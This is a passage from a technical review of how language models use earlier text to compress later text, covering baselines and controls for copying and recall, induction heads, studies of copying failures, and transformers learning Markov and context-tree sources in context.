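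For ordinary text, the usual substitute is B's code length after an unrelated text. Chen and colleagues also computed this, by pairing each second half with the first half of another passage. The model then has earlier text to condition on in both runs. But this baseline is also biased, because an unrelated text can make the model's predictions of B worse. *CLUB* (2020) proves that even with the true conditional probabilities, the average difference in code length between mismatched and matched pairs is at least as large as the mutual information.

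A coin example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose half of all coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half land heads 10% of the time. A is a record of one coin's flips, long enough to make it obvious which kind of coin it is, and B is one more flip of the same coin.

| What precedes B | Average cost of B |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 bit |
| A record of the same coin | 0.47 bits |
| A record of another coin, taken for the same one | 1.74 bits |

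The mutual information is 1.00 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Measured against the other coin's record, the saving is 1.27 bits, more than twice as much, because that record favors the wrong side half the time. A good predictor trained on many unrelated records joined together would make less confident predictions, and the bias would be smaller. With real text it is hard to know how much a model lowers its confidence in this way, so it is worth measuring the saving from both baselines. If L(B) and the code length of B after an unrelated text give similar savings, neither problem is likely to be serious.

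The formula also describes an average over many pairs. The saving for a single pair can be much larger than the mutual information, or negative. For this reason, Guo and colleagues say that their score for one pair of documents is not an estimate of the mutual information.

### The controls

The unrelated text that replaces A should match it in genre, format and length, so that the comparison cancels the effects of these features. If A is a newspaper report on a flood, the replacement might be a report on a strike from the same newspaper. Any reduction in B's compressed length with the strike report comes from adjusting to newspaper prose. Apart from the bias just described, any further reduction with the flood report comes from something more specific.

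Guo and colleagues ran a graded version of this control. They took 300 pairs of a source and a document that included a rewritten passage from it. They cut the source passage into eight chunks and replaced none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of them with news text of about the same length. The saving on the rewritten parts was about 0.24 bits per token larger with all eight genuine chunks than with none. On newly written parts of the same documents, it was only about 0.02 larger. The documents were scientific and the replacements came from news, so genre also varied. But a better match in genre should have increased the saving on the new parts too, and that saving barely changed, so most of the effect must come from the particular content of the source.

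Shuffling A tests whether its order matters. *The quoter model* (2017), a study of how written information spreads between people, points out that shuffling a text preserves its word frequencies but destroys much of its information. If a shuffled newspaper report saves as much as the original, the model was probably using its vocabulary, such as the names of the river and the town. Scrambled words may also lead the model to expect more scrambled words, so it is sensible to try shuffling whole sentences too. If A is a list of independent examples of a rule, changing their order should do no harm, so the test should instead shuffle which output is paired with which input.

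Masking controls for copying by leaving a token of B out of both sums if it and the few tokens before it also occur together in A. The model still reads the token, but any saving on it no longer counts. With a window of two tokens, the mask removes everything that a simple induction head could have predicted correctly. With a window of four, it removes only longer phrases, so a careful test would report results for several windows. Masking is a harsh control, because a model may have had other reasons to expect a repeated phrase. It also keeps the tokens that copying gets wrong. If A contains "the mill bridge" and B contains "the mill owner", an attempt to copy means that "owner" takes more bits to encode, which reduces the measured saving from A.

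Guo and colleagues do not use such a mask, but their results show why one would help. Language models had rewritten the copied passages, yet a simple count of shared character sequences detected the copying nearly as well as the saving did. The count had an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 0.90, compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for the saving. The rewritten passages must therefore have kept a good deal of their original wording, and repeated strings may account for much of the saving.

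They also tried 1,600 pairs of news articles about the same event, like the two flood reports. The average saving was high enough to count as plagiarism in 63% of the pairs, while the overlap in four-word phrases was high enough in only 32%. The difference might come from facts that the articles share but word differently, as the hypothesis predicts. But news articles often reuse text from each other, and nobody had recorded which of these did. The share of tokens with a positive saving was high enough in only 9% of pairs, which suggests that the savings came from relatively few tokens. Masking the repeated phrases and measuring again would show whether those tokens were copied.

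Changing the wording of A removes text the model could copy, instead of subtracting the effect of copying afterwards. A paraphrase keeps the language and usually some phrases. A translation removes nearly all the phrases but keeps names and numbers, and it may add the translator's habits, as the Russian works show. Artificial data can be re-coded so that A is in one alphabet and B is in another, which leaves no string that can recur. The re-coding must preserve the shared structure. A change of alphabet preserves the rule "every third symbol repeats the first" but not "q is usually followed by u".

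Most of these changes don't prevent cued recall, since a translated newspaper report can still prompt a model to recall a magazine report it has memorised. The cleanest remedy is to use material that did not exist when training ended. New documents often contain old text, so it is safer to draw a rule and a text at random after training than to rely on a recent publication date. For older material, researchers can try to detect whether a model has memorised a text, but this is less certain.

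### How the saving should grow

Varying the amount of material in A also helps. If A and B share one rule, the saving on B should grow a little with each new example in A until the rule is clear, then level off, because it can't exceed the information in the rule. In the earlier example of two records of the same coin, 1,000 flips in A save 3.9 bits on B. No number of flips could save more than 4.4 bits, which is the extra length needed to encode B when B comes first and the coin's bias has to be learned from it.

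A test with too few examples can fail to show that a model uses a rule. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) compare the fixed number of bits needed to describe a rule with the bits it saves, which grow with every item. If a rule takes 20 bits more to describe than a crude shortcut and saves half a bit more on each item, it gives a shorter total description only after 40 items. Their theory concerns networks that learn by training and may not carry over exactly to a frozen model reading its input, but a test with five examples might still find only the shortcut.

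In natural text, code length may never level off. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) measured it in books and scientific papers with four models, and found that it kept falling smoothly through twelve doublings of the context. Scheibner and colleagues describe a simple model of text in which code length can keep falling because the reader estimates a hidden variable more and more precisely. Long documents also share many things at once, from a topic to the name of a minor character. A plateau is therefore good evidence of a single shared rule, but its absence in a pair of real documents is little evidence either way.

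### What each explanation predicts

The table lists the results expected from the controls if there were only one cause. "Adjustment" means adapting to the genre and format.

| Measurement | Adjustment | Copying | Cued recall | Shared structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where in B the saving falls | Mostly near the start | Only on repeated strings | From the first item, even on details that A can't reveal | On tokens that the shared rule or fact helps to predict |
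| Unrelated text replaces A | Stays | Disappears | Disappears | Disappears |
| Mask repeated phrases | Stays | Disappears | Mostly stays | Mostly stays |
| Translate or re-code A | Mostly stays | Disappears, except on names and numbers | May stay | Stays if the structure survives |
| Use material invented after training | Stays | Stays | Disappears | Stays |
| Add more items to A | Soon stops growing | Grows only if the new items repeat strings from B | Jumps once the cue is sufficient | Grows, then levels off near the information in the rule |

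Each explanation predicts a different result in the first and last rows, but the controls between them are less decisive on their own. Masking, for example, can't distinguish recall from shared structure, and new material can't distinguish copying from either shared structure or adjustment. Real savings will usually have several sources, so the controls have to show how many bits come from each.

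### An invented example

The following warehouse, its stock lists and all the measurements are invented. Each list has 40 lines, and each line has a product and a shelf letter, such as "hinge K". The letter depends on the material. In this warehouse, metal goes on shelf K, wood on R, glass on D and cloth on T. Every warehouse chooses four different letters at random from the same 16, so the rule contains

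log₂(16 × 15 × 14 × 13) ≈ 15.4 bits.

Lists A and B come from the same warehouse and end with the same sentence about returning keys. They have no products in common, and because a computer drew the products at random after the model was trained, A contains no information about which products are in B. List U comes from a different warehouse and has different letters and a different closing sentence. The figures are the average number of bits needed to encode B, over many such sets of lists.

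| What precedes B | Closing sentence | Shelf letters | Products and layout | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36 | 24 | 560 | 620 |
| U | 32 | 18 | 535 | 585 |
| A | 2 | 3 | 535 | 540 |
| A, with its letters shuffled among the lines | 2 | 8 | 535 | 545 |
| A, translated into French | 10 | 5 | 535 | 550 |
| A, with Greek shelf letters | 2 | 18 | 535 | 555 |
| A, for a model trained on both lists | 2 | 1 | 362 | 365 |

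The raw saving is 620 − 540 = 80 bits, about five times the information in the rule. U saves 35 bits just by showing the model what a stock list looks like, which leaves 45. Masking the closing sentence, which B repeats word for word, removes another 30. The remaining 15 bits are all saved on the shelf letters, where the rule should help.

When the letters in A are shuffled, A still shows which four letters the warehouse uses, but not which material each one belongs to. The letters then take 8 bits to encode, so 10 of the 15 bits saved come from knowing which letters are used and 5 from knowing which material each letter belongs to. An ideal predictor would divide its 15.4 bits similarly, into 10.8 and 4.6.

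Translating the list into French hardly affects the letters, which take 5 bits to encode. "Charnière K" has no phrase in common with "kettle K", so the model must be using the fact that hinges and kettles are both metal. The closing sentence still takes fairly few bits, 10, because the model can work out most of it from the French. The mask therefore discarded some bits that did not depend on matching strings.

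With Greek letters in A, the saving on B's shelf letters disappears. The re-coding destroyed the rule, because knowing that metal goes on shelf κ doesn't reveal that B will put it on K. This row alone therefore doesn't show that the model had been copying.

The last row is for a second model, which performs like the first on unfamiliar lists but had both of these lists in its training data. After A, it saves 173 bits on the products compared with 535 after U. A contains no information about B's products, so those bits can only have come from the weights. This is the clearest sign of recall the test can give. It requires an artificial source, because with two real flood reports we couldn't calculate how much information A contains about B.

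With an artificial source, the true entropy can also serve as the baseline. Without A, even a perfect predictor would need 15.4 bits for the shelf letters. The first model needs 3 bits after A, so on average it has used at least 12.4 bits of the information the lists share. The remaining 2.6 bits of the 15-bit saving measured against U come from the model's poor initial predictions of the letters after U, when it may have given too much probability to the wrong warehouse's shelves.

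Finally, one can cut A down to products of one material, then two, and so on. Relative to the true entropy, a predictor could then save at most 4.0 bits on B's letters with one material, 7.9 with two, 11.7 with three and 15.4 with all four. Further lines would not increase the saving. If a model uses the rule, its savings should rise in similar steps without exceeding these limits, whereas the model trained on both lists might save most of its 173 bits after two or three products, once it could recognise the list.

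## How much of the saving is copying of repeated text?

Copying is easiest to study in a text where repetition is the only pattern a model can use. Suppose a text consists of 500 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, followed by the same 500 tokens again. The first time, even an ideal predictor needs log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits for each token, or about 7,800 bits for all 500. A language model will need more, because its probabilities are fitted to ordinary text. The second time, a model that gives each correct token after the first a probability of 99% needs about 7 bits for those tokens, plus perhaps 16 for the first, because nothing yet shows that the string is repeating.

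Almost all the bits needed to encode the repeated string are saved. Only copying can explain this, because no rule connects the tokens and the string is new, so the model can't have memorised it. The saving is about 2,000 times the 3.9 bits from the shared coin. But repeating a string takes much less learning than estimating a coin's bias, which is a reason to rank copying lower in a measure of learning.

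A model can easily find the right place in such a string, because only about five of the 500 tokens are likely to appear anywhere else in it by chance. For nearly every token, the model can look for the one earlier occurrence and repeat the token that followed it.

### The two-head circuit

Transformers copy repeated text with two attention heads in different layers. Suppose the input contains "mill bridge" and, much later, "mill" again. The first head, a previous-token head, adds to each position a record of the token before it, so the position of "bridge" now records "mill". When "mill" appears again, the second head, an induction head, attends to the position with that record and raises the probability of "bridge". One layer is not enough in a standard transformer, because a head there can compare the second "mill" only with "bridge" itself, and the position of "bridge" does not yet record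 the token before it.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers of up to 13 billion parameters through training and proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning. To count as an induction head, an attention head had to attend to the token that came after an earlier occurrence of the current one, and make the model more likely to predict that same token next. They tested for this on repeated random sequences, because on meaningful text a head could pass just by picking words that plausibly come next.

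"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. Early in training, this difference was less than 0.15 nats (about 0.2 bits). Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, it rose abruptly to about 0.4 nats (0.6 bits) and stayed there. Induction heads formed during the same period.

Timing alone is weak evidence, so Olsson and colleagues also altered the models. One-layer models normally show no such jump, but they did when a small change to the architecture let a head match on the previous token directly. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads removed almost all of the in-context learning. The researchers acknowledged that their evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

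In the paper's test on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, most of the changes in prediction during the jump were on repeated tokens. The last token of "The Dursleys" became much easier to predict. "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" became harder to predict, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Some heads in the 13-billion-parameter model could do more than repeat strings. One attended to the corresponding word when the same text appeared in English, French and German. Another worked on lines that each followed one of four templates and ended with the template's number. At "January bird", it attended mainly to "April fish", which has the same pattern, and not to "grey bird", which shares a word. On a range of similar problems, about 65% of its attention went to the correct lines. Both heads also copied random sequences. The warehouse lists in the compression test have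 much the same form as the template problems, so a head that finds "bridge" after "mill" might also find the shelf letter of another metal product. Evidence that induction heads are active therefore doesn't show that a saving comes from copying.

### How much ordinary text repeats

*Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) reports that about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of web text, have already appeared in the preceding context of up to 4,000 tokens. That figure includes repeats of common tokens such as "the" and commas. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) used a stricter test on another collection, the Pile, counting a token only if it had already followed the same preceding token in that context. 31.7% of tokens met this test, so a simple induction head could be right almost a third of the time.

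Neither figure is a share of the bits. Predicting "the" after "of" takes few bits whether or not the phrase has occurred before, so copying it saves little, while copying an unusual surname on its second appearance may save a dozen bits. Similarly, the amount of overlap between a retrieved document and the text a model has to predict doesn't show how many bits the overlap saves.

One way to isolate copying would be to give it a separate part of the network. Godey and Artzi added a "copy-paste head" that points to an earlier position and proposes the token there. A gate λ, which the model learns, mixes this proposal with the ordinary prediction:

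p = (1 − λ) p_ordinary + λ p_copy.

They trained models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters with and without the extra head. At the largest size, the extra head lowered perplexity (2 to the power of the average bits per token) by 0.5 to 1.5 points on documents outside the training collection. Models with the extra head also had fewer induction heads, which suggests that it had taken over some of their function.

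The improvement is a poor measure of the bits that ordinary transformers fail to save by copying, because predictions also improved on tokens where the model hardly used the copy-paste head. Godey and Artzi attribute much of the benefit to training, because the head gives the error signal a second route into the network.

### Training without repeated phrases

Şahin and colleagues did the opposite and removed the incentive to copy. Their method, HAPAX, is named after *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text. During training, it applies the two-token mask from the compression test within each context. If "the mill bridge" appears twice, the second "mill" and the second "bridge" don't count towards the loss.

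They trained two one-billion-parameter models from the same starting weights on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with HAPAX, which ignored 13.2 billion of them. To test copying, they gave each model 25 random tokens followed by the first 24 again, and asked it to predict the 25th. They also trained a third model, for the first 5,000 steps only, ignoring as many tokens as HAPAX did but choosing them at random.

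| After 5,000 steps | Accuracy on repeated random tokens | Loss on held-out text (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| Random tokens ignored | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| HAPAX | 13.3% | 3.76 |

The control shows that having fewer tokens to learn from made almost no difference. By the end of training, at step 19,900, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% below the ordinary model's, so it seems to have regained some ability to copy. Only one of its 128 attention heads ever scored above 80% on the matching test for induction heads, compared with 12 in the ordinary model.

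The gap in loss between HAPAX and ordinary training is 1.09 nats, or about 1.6 bits per token. This gap probably overstates how much copying saves, because HAPAX counts only the loss on tokens that don't complete an earlier pair, which rewards a model for predicting that phrases won't recur. The HAPAX model's accuracy on repeated passages of natural text fell as training went on. Of its ten heads that best matched earlier passages, six made the correct token less likely, compared with two in the ordinary model. A model that simply couldn't copy would need fewer bits for repeated phrases than one that had learned to avoid predicting them.

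Comparing the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens, as Olsson and colleagues did, gives a better indication. This measure showed the familiar jump in the ordinary model but got worse during training under HAPAX. When Şahin and colleagues recomputed it using only texts in which simple copying could predict neither token, the jump disappeared and the two models no longer differed significantly. So the sudden gain from context reported in 2022 probably came mostly from copying. This result doesn't give an exact percentage, and it concerns single documents, which usually repeat more of their own wording than two separate reports on a flood would share. Still, a saving on ordinary text, measured without a mask, is weak evidence of anything beyond copying.

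### Which abilities survived

The HAPAX model could still learn from examples. Şahin and colleagues tested 34 "abstractive" tasks, in which the model has to produce an answer instead of extracting it from the input. For example, after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the answer is "Cairo". Each prompt had five worked examples. Some tasks have so few possible answers that the right one often appears among the examples, so the researchers also ran a version in which it never did.

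| Tasks | Ordinary model | HAPAX | Ordinary model, answer never in examples | HAPAX, answer never in examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Linguistic (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Word translation (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Sentence-level (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All (34) | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

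In the standard version, HAPAX and the ordinary model differed significantly on 22 tasks, and HAPAX did better on 13 of them. It did much worse only on the three sentence-level tasks. On those tasks, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 39.2% to 4.7% when the examples no longer included the answer, so it had mostly been repeating answers from its input.

When the correct answer was excluded from the examples, HAPAX did better on 26 of the 28 tasks that showed a significant difference. This doesn't necessarily mean it was better at abstraction, because every answer in the examples was then wrong for the new case, which put a model that tends to copy at a disadvantage. The more modest conclusion is that a model can learn these tasks without first becoming good at copying. The two models also began to learn them at about the same point in training. HAPAX still developed function-vector heads,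 which carry information about the task, and these remained important for its answers.

The experiment doesn't rule out that the remaining ability to copy helped. A stricter version of HAPAX also ignored tokens that closely resembled a repeated pair, such as the same word with and without a space in front. It ignored 52.5% of all tokens, and its accuracy on repeated random tokens was 89% lower than the ordinary model's. Of the 24 standard tasks with a significant difference, it did worse than the ordinary model in 17. With the answer excluded, it did better in 16 of 26. Some of the losses may have occurred because the stricter mask removed so much useful training signal.

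The models were also weak, as the 4% to 6% on translation shows. The main results come from one training run for each kind of model, although a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters gave similar trends. The results also don't show that ordinary models solve abstract tasks without their induction heads, since models that have these heads may well use them.

### Repetitive strings

A model that copies by matching should have the most trouble with strings where every short passage occurs many times. Two 2026 papers found this in large commercial models.

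Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, asked models to reproduce strings of 30 to 3,000 lowercase letters. Each string was made of random letters, blocks of a single repeated letter averaging 101 letters long, or one letter throughout. They tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 on 50 strings of each length and type, and counted only perfect copies as correct. The models copied random letters almost perfectly, but with repeated letters they sometimes stopped too early or kept going far too long. Qwen3.5 returned nothing for 69 of its 250 single-letter strings and 43 of its 250 block strings, which never happened with random letters.

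*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus in June 2026. One task was to copy strings of two symbols, and another was to turn a list of 200 to 500 periodic measurements into a Python list. Every model failed on a substantial share of the strings, and accuracy fell as the strings got longer, often to well below 50%.

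Wen and colleagues also varied the repetition directly in a test of three of the models. They repeated a random block of 4 to 10 symbols until the string had 1,000 symbols, then flipped each symbol with a probability between 2% and 30%. Fewer flips leave more blocks identical and make the string simpler for a person to describe, but the models copied strings with fewer flips less accurately. Many runs in both papers had reasoning off or set low, so the models often had little chance to count or check.

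Both papers give much the same explanation. A model could copy by position, taking the 40th symbol of the output from the 40th symbol of the input, or by context, matching the last few symbols it wrote to the same symbols in the input and repeating what came next. Matching works on random text because a few symbols are enough to identify a place. In "abababab", the last few symbols match several places. In a string of 300 b's, they match nearly every place, so the next letter is obvious but matching doesn't determine when to stop.

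Wen and colleagues trained a small transformer to copy strings and found signs of both methods. Some attention went to the markers around the string, which can serve as reference points for position, and some went to matching passages. In the last layer, attention went to the correct symbol and also to incorrect nearby symbols at regular intervals.

Guo, Yang and colleagues also trained small transformers on a mixture of all three types of string, with lengths of up to 2,000. The models differed in how they represented position. These are the shares of perfect copies near the maximum length, averaged over three runs:

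| How the model represents position | Random letters | Blocks | One letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explicit representation | 75% | 0% | 5% |
| ALiBi, which favours nearby tokens | 99.7% | 93% | 12% |
| RoPE, used in most leading models | 97% | 81% | 26% |
| VO-Rotation | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Training on repetitive strings was therefore not enough for the standard designs. VO-Rotation can encode a token's distance from a marker as the remainders after division by 5, 7, 11 and 13. That combination of remainders is unique up to 5,005, the product of the four numbers. On random strings longer than those in training, the model's accuracy averaged 98% up to a length of 5,000 but was 0.35% at 5,008. A model that matched local passages should not have failed at that length, so this one was almost certainly copying by position.

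### Exact copies and code length

A model that fails to copy a text exactly can still compress the repeated text well. When a model generates a copy, it reads its own output, so one wrong token can make it lose its place. When a researcher measures code length, the model reads the true text throughout, even after a wrong prediction. In the earlier example of 500 random tokens, if the model gives the correct token a probability of 99% everywhere except in one place, where it gives 1%, the second copy takes about 14 bits instead of 7. The model has still saved almost all of the 7,800 bits, but a test of exact copying would count this as a failure if the model picked a likelier, wrong token in that place.

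A model can also copy text perfectly when the code length is high. Suppose that the correct token always gets a probability of 40% and no other token gets as much. A model that outputs its most likely token then makes a perfect copy, although the code length is 661 bits. The two measures agree only when the model samples each token according to its probabilities. The chance of an exact copy is then 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the code length in bits, so it is less than 1% at 7 bits.

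Stopping is a similar case. While copying 300 b's, a model that can't count could give another b a probability of 300/301 at every step and the end marker 1/301. If it always output the most likely token, it would never stop. Yet with these probabilities, the whole string, including the end marker, takes only about 10 bits to encode.

Repetitive strings also leave little for copying to save. If an ideal predictor knows the length of a string and how it was generated, it needs the following numbers of bits without an earlier copy:

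| 1,000 letters | Bits |
|---|---|
| Random | 4,700 |
| Blocks averaging 101 letters | about 126 |
| One letter throughout | 4.7 |

An earlier copy of a string can save this predictor at most the number of bits the string would have needed without it. The large savings are therefore on random strings, which the commercial models copy almost perfectly. The copying failures are mostly on strings that need few bits anyway.

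Neither paper reports code lengths for the commercial models' copies, but Wen and colleagues report the loss of some models they trained themselves. They compared RoPE with 2D-RoPE, which gives each token a row and a column, so that a symbol and its copy on the next line have nearly the same column number. After training, two models with 730 million parameters had almost the same loss on held-out web text, 2.381 nats per token for RoPE and 2.388 for 2D-RoPE, a difference of about 0.01 bits per token. The researchers then trained both models further on copying short strings and tested them on a different, highly repetitive kind. At the 4K test length, RoPE copied 1.1% of the strings perfectly and 2D-RoPE copied all of them perfectly.

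## Can models learn a shared rule when there is nothing to copy?

To rule out copying, researchers can generate data from a rule whose output seldom repeats a long passage. Because they know the rule, they can also compare a model's predictions with those of an ideal predictor. Small transformers trained on such data come very close to the ideal. Models trained on ordinary text also find patterns in bit strings and images, but it is much less clear whether they learned a rule or recognised one they already knew.

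### From copying to counting

In a Markov chain of order k, the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the last k symbols. In an order-1 chain with the symbols a, b and c, for example, an a might be followed by b 60% of the time, by c 30% and by another a 10%. A predictor that knows these probabilities needs 1.30 bits on average for the symbol after an a. A predictor that gives 99% probability to whichever symbol followed the previous a needs about 4.1 bits, far more than the 1.58 bits needed when giving all three symbols equal probability.

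A good predictor therefore has to count how often each letter follows another. Suppose the letter "a" has been followed six times by "b", three times by "c" and once by another "a". If all sets of probabilities were equally likely at the start, the ideal estimate of the probability that "b" comes after "a" is (6 + 1)/(10 + 3), or 54%. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) describes this kind of estimate, which adds a small constant to each count, as optimal for chains of any fixed order whose probabilities are drawn independently for each context.

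In such experiments, the researchers draw new probabilities for every sequence, so the weights can't store them. Two-layer transformers in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) nearly reached the ideal loss. During training, their loss fell quickly, hardly moved for a long time and then dropped suddenly, much like the jump that accompanies induction heads in language models. In *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025) found that the transformer estimated new chains from context only when it and its training set were above a threshold size. Below that threshold, it memorised the patterns of its training chains.

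These models do learn something new from their input, but counting is still similar to copying. An attention head that attends equally to every earlier *a* and copies what followed each one produces the frequencies needed for the estimate.

The transformers in *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) were trained on a mix of order-1 and order-3 chains, so they also had to identify the order of each new chain. They did so, and used statistics of the matching length. Order-3 statistics can also describe an order-1 chain, but each estimate then rests on fewer observations, because with three symbols there are 27 possible triples to count after, instead of 3 single symbols. The transformers therefore selected a type of rule they had learned in training, then estimated probabilities they had never seen.

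Selecting a known rule takes fewer bits than learning a new one. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained one transformer on coins that land heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and another on coins with any bias. They then gave both the same sequences from coins of the first kind. The first transformer only had to identify which of two known biases the coin had, and it needed 2.293 fewer bits than the second over 256 flips. For ideal predictors with the same prior knowledge, the difference was 2.290 bits.

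### Context tree weighting

The amount of context needed to predict a word usually varies. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a few preceding words are enough to predict "variety" in "a wide variety", while "summarization" at the end of a list depends on a longer stretch of the sentence. A variable-order Markov chain has this property. In one such chain with the symbols a, b and c, the last symbol alone determines the probabilities of the next symbol if it is b or c, but if it is a, the symbol before it matters too. This gives five cases, the endings b, c, aa, ba and ca, which form the leaves of a context tree.

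A predictor now has to learn the tree as well as the probabilities at its leaves. As Tian explains in the slides, endings that are too short give incorrect statistics, and endings that are too long waste data. Context tree weighting, an algorithm from 1995, avoids having to choose by averaging over every possible tree. For each ending s, it calculates E(s), the probability of all the symbols that have followed s so far if longer endings make no difference. It then calculates

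W(s) = λ E(s) + (1 − λ) × (the product of W over all endings one symbol longer than s),

where λ is the prior probability that the tree stops at s. At the maximum length, W(s) is simply E(s). The algorithm works from the longest endings to the empty one, whose W is the probability of the whole sequence.

Suppose there are two symbols, the maximum length is 1 and λ is 1/2. After an initial 1, the sequence continues 01010101. The probabilities come from the formula used for the coin with an unknown bias.

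| Hypothesis | Probability of the eight symbols | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The previous symbol makes no difference | 4! × 4!/9! = 1/630 | 9.30 |
| The previous symbol matters | 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/25 | 4.64 |
| Context tree weighting | half of each, about 1/48 | 5.59 |

The algorithm needs less than one bit more than the better hypothesis, even though the better one wasn't specified in advance. It now assigns an 82% probability to the next symbol being 0. With three symbols and endings of up to five symbols, there are about 6 × 10²⁵ trees, but the algorithm only keeps counts for 364 endings. It is also the exact Bayesian method for these sources, provided that λ and the prior for the probabilities match how the researchers drew the trees.

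Zhou and colleagues trained transformers with one to six layers on sequences of 1,536 symbols from random trees of this size, and tested them on new trees. Those with two or more layers all followed context tree weighting fairly closely at every position, and adding layers beyond about four seemed to bring no further benefit. The one-layer transformer did little better than a predictor that ignores order and counts how often each symbol occurs.

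Networks made only of attention layers did considerably worse, although similar networks can learn fixed-order chains. This is good evidence that the two-head copying circuit isn't enough here. Zhou and colleagues also proved that a transformer with two more layers than the maximum ending length can carry out the algorithm exactly. That would take seven layers in this case, so the two-layer transformers must have used an approximation. The researchers suggest that attention collects the counts and that the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, learn to blend them.

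In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) obtained similar results with two symbols and trees up to 24 levels deep. On 6,000 new sequences of 256 symbols, their largest transformer needed no more bits than context tree weighting, and on an example sequence the two made nearly the same predictions. As mentioned earlier, this transformer failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, although context tree weighting works at any length. LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, did much better on the longer sequences, probably because a transformer represents positions explicitly and this one had never trained on the later positions. The transformer had therefore learned to imitate the algorithm up to a certain length, but had not learned the algorithm itself.

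### A symbol that has never occurred before

Models can still copy in even a good test with context trees, because the current ending has usually occurred before. Feder and Urbanke ruled this out by looking only at positions where the current token appears for the first time. An induction head then has no earlier occurrence to find, and nothing in the sequence directly shows what tends to follow the token.

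A predictor can still save bits if the tokens share a rule. In one source, each sequence has its own overall distribution, which ranks 64 tokens from common to rare. Each token has its own distribution over what comes next, which is a randomly distorted version of the overall one. A number between 0 and 8, called the depth, sets how strong the distortions are. A predictor can estimate the overall distribution from what follows other tokens, then use it when a token appears for the first time.

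A uniform guess among 64 tokens takes 6 bits. At depth 1, after 64 tokens of context, an eight-layer transformer used 0.79 fewer bits than this guess. At every depth and length tested, it was within 0.015 bits of the ideal Bayesian predictor, which is given how the source works but not the ranking or the distortions.

Simple word counts can't explain this result. At depth 8, where counts are a poor guide to the overall distribution, a predictor that relied on them needed 0.21 bits more than the ideal, compared with 0.01 for the transformer. Feder and Urbanke also trained transformers on a source where the only overall distribution the tokens shared was a uniform one. These transformers correctly made almost perfectly uniform predictions for a new token. So the transformers used evidence from other tokens only when their training data had made it informative.

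The same was true of copying. At depth 0, the order of the tokens carries no information, and a predictor that tries to use it needs more bits. At depth 3, after 64 tokens, using the order saved the ideal predictor 0.262 bits per token. The researchers estimated the transformer's saving at 0.263 bits by comparing the transformer with a second one trained on shuffled sequences.

A harder source hid the shared structure. Each of its 16 tokens stood for a pair of values, one with two options and one with eight, and each value followed its own Markov chain. The assignment of tokens to pairs changed with every sequence, so the model had to discover it from the order of the tokens. These are the extra bits per token, compared with a predictor that knew everything about the sequence's source, after 1,024 tokens:

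| Predictor | Extra bits per token |
|---|---|
| Two-layer transformers, two runs | 0.143 and 0.134 |
| Exact Bayes, unaware of the pairs | 0.124 |
| Eight-layer transformers, two runs | 0.040 and 0.040 |
| Exact Bayes, aware that there are pairs | 0.038 |

The two-layer transformers did no better than a predictor that ignores the structure. The larger transformers used nearly all of it, but they also trained on four times as many sequences, so the improvement can't be attributed to size alone.

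The rules these models learned were only partly new, because the particular pairs and probabilities changed each time but there were always pairs. Feder and Urbanke tested transformers on sequences from outside the family used in training. The transformers had trained on pairs of eight values each, with the same assignment of tokens to pairs in every sequence, and the test scrambled that assignment. After 1,024 tokens, one of these transformers still needed 2.31 extra bits per token. The ideal predictor for the original family needed 2.30, and the theory predicts that this predictor would always need extra bits, however long the sequence. In this respect, the transformer closely matched a Bayesian predictor that didn't have the right hypothesis.

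All of these transformers were small, with at most 26 million parameters. Feder and Urbanke suggest that language models would likewise keep needing extra bits to encode text unlike their training data. But internet text contains so many different rules that it is hard to say what would count as unlike it.

### The outputs of random programs

One answer is to make the family as large as possible. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far. A program of ℓ bits gets a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. No computer can run this predictor exactly, because there are infinitely many programs and some never stop.

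With such a family, selecting a rule and learning one differ only in degree. The family already includes every computable rule, and an unusual rule has a low weight, so it takes more bits of evidence to find. By the bound for Bayesian mixtures, a rule that needs a 30-bit program takes at most about 30 bits to identify.

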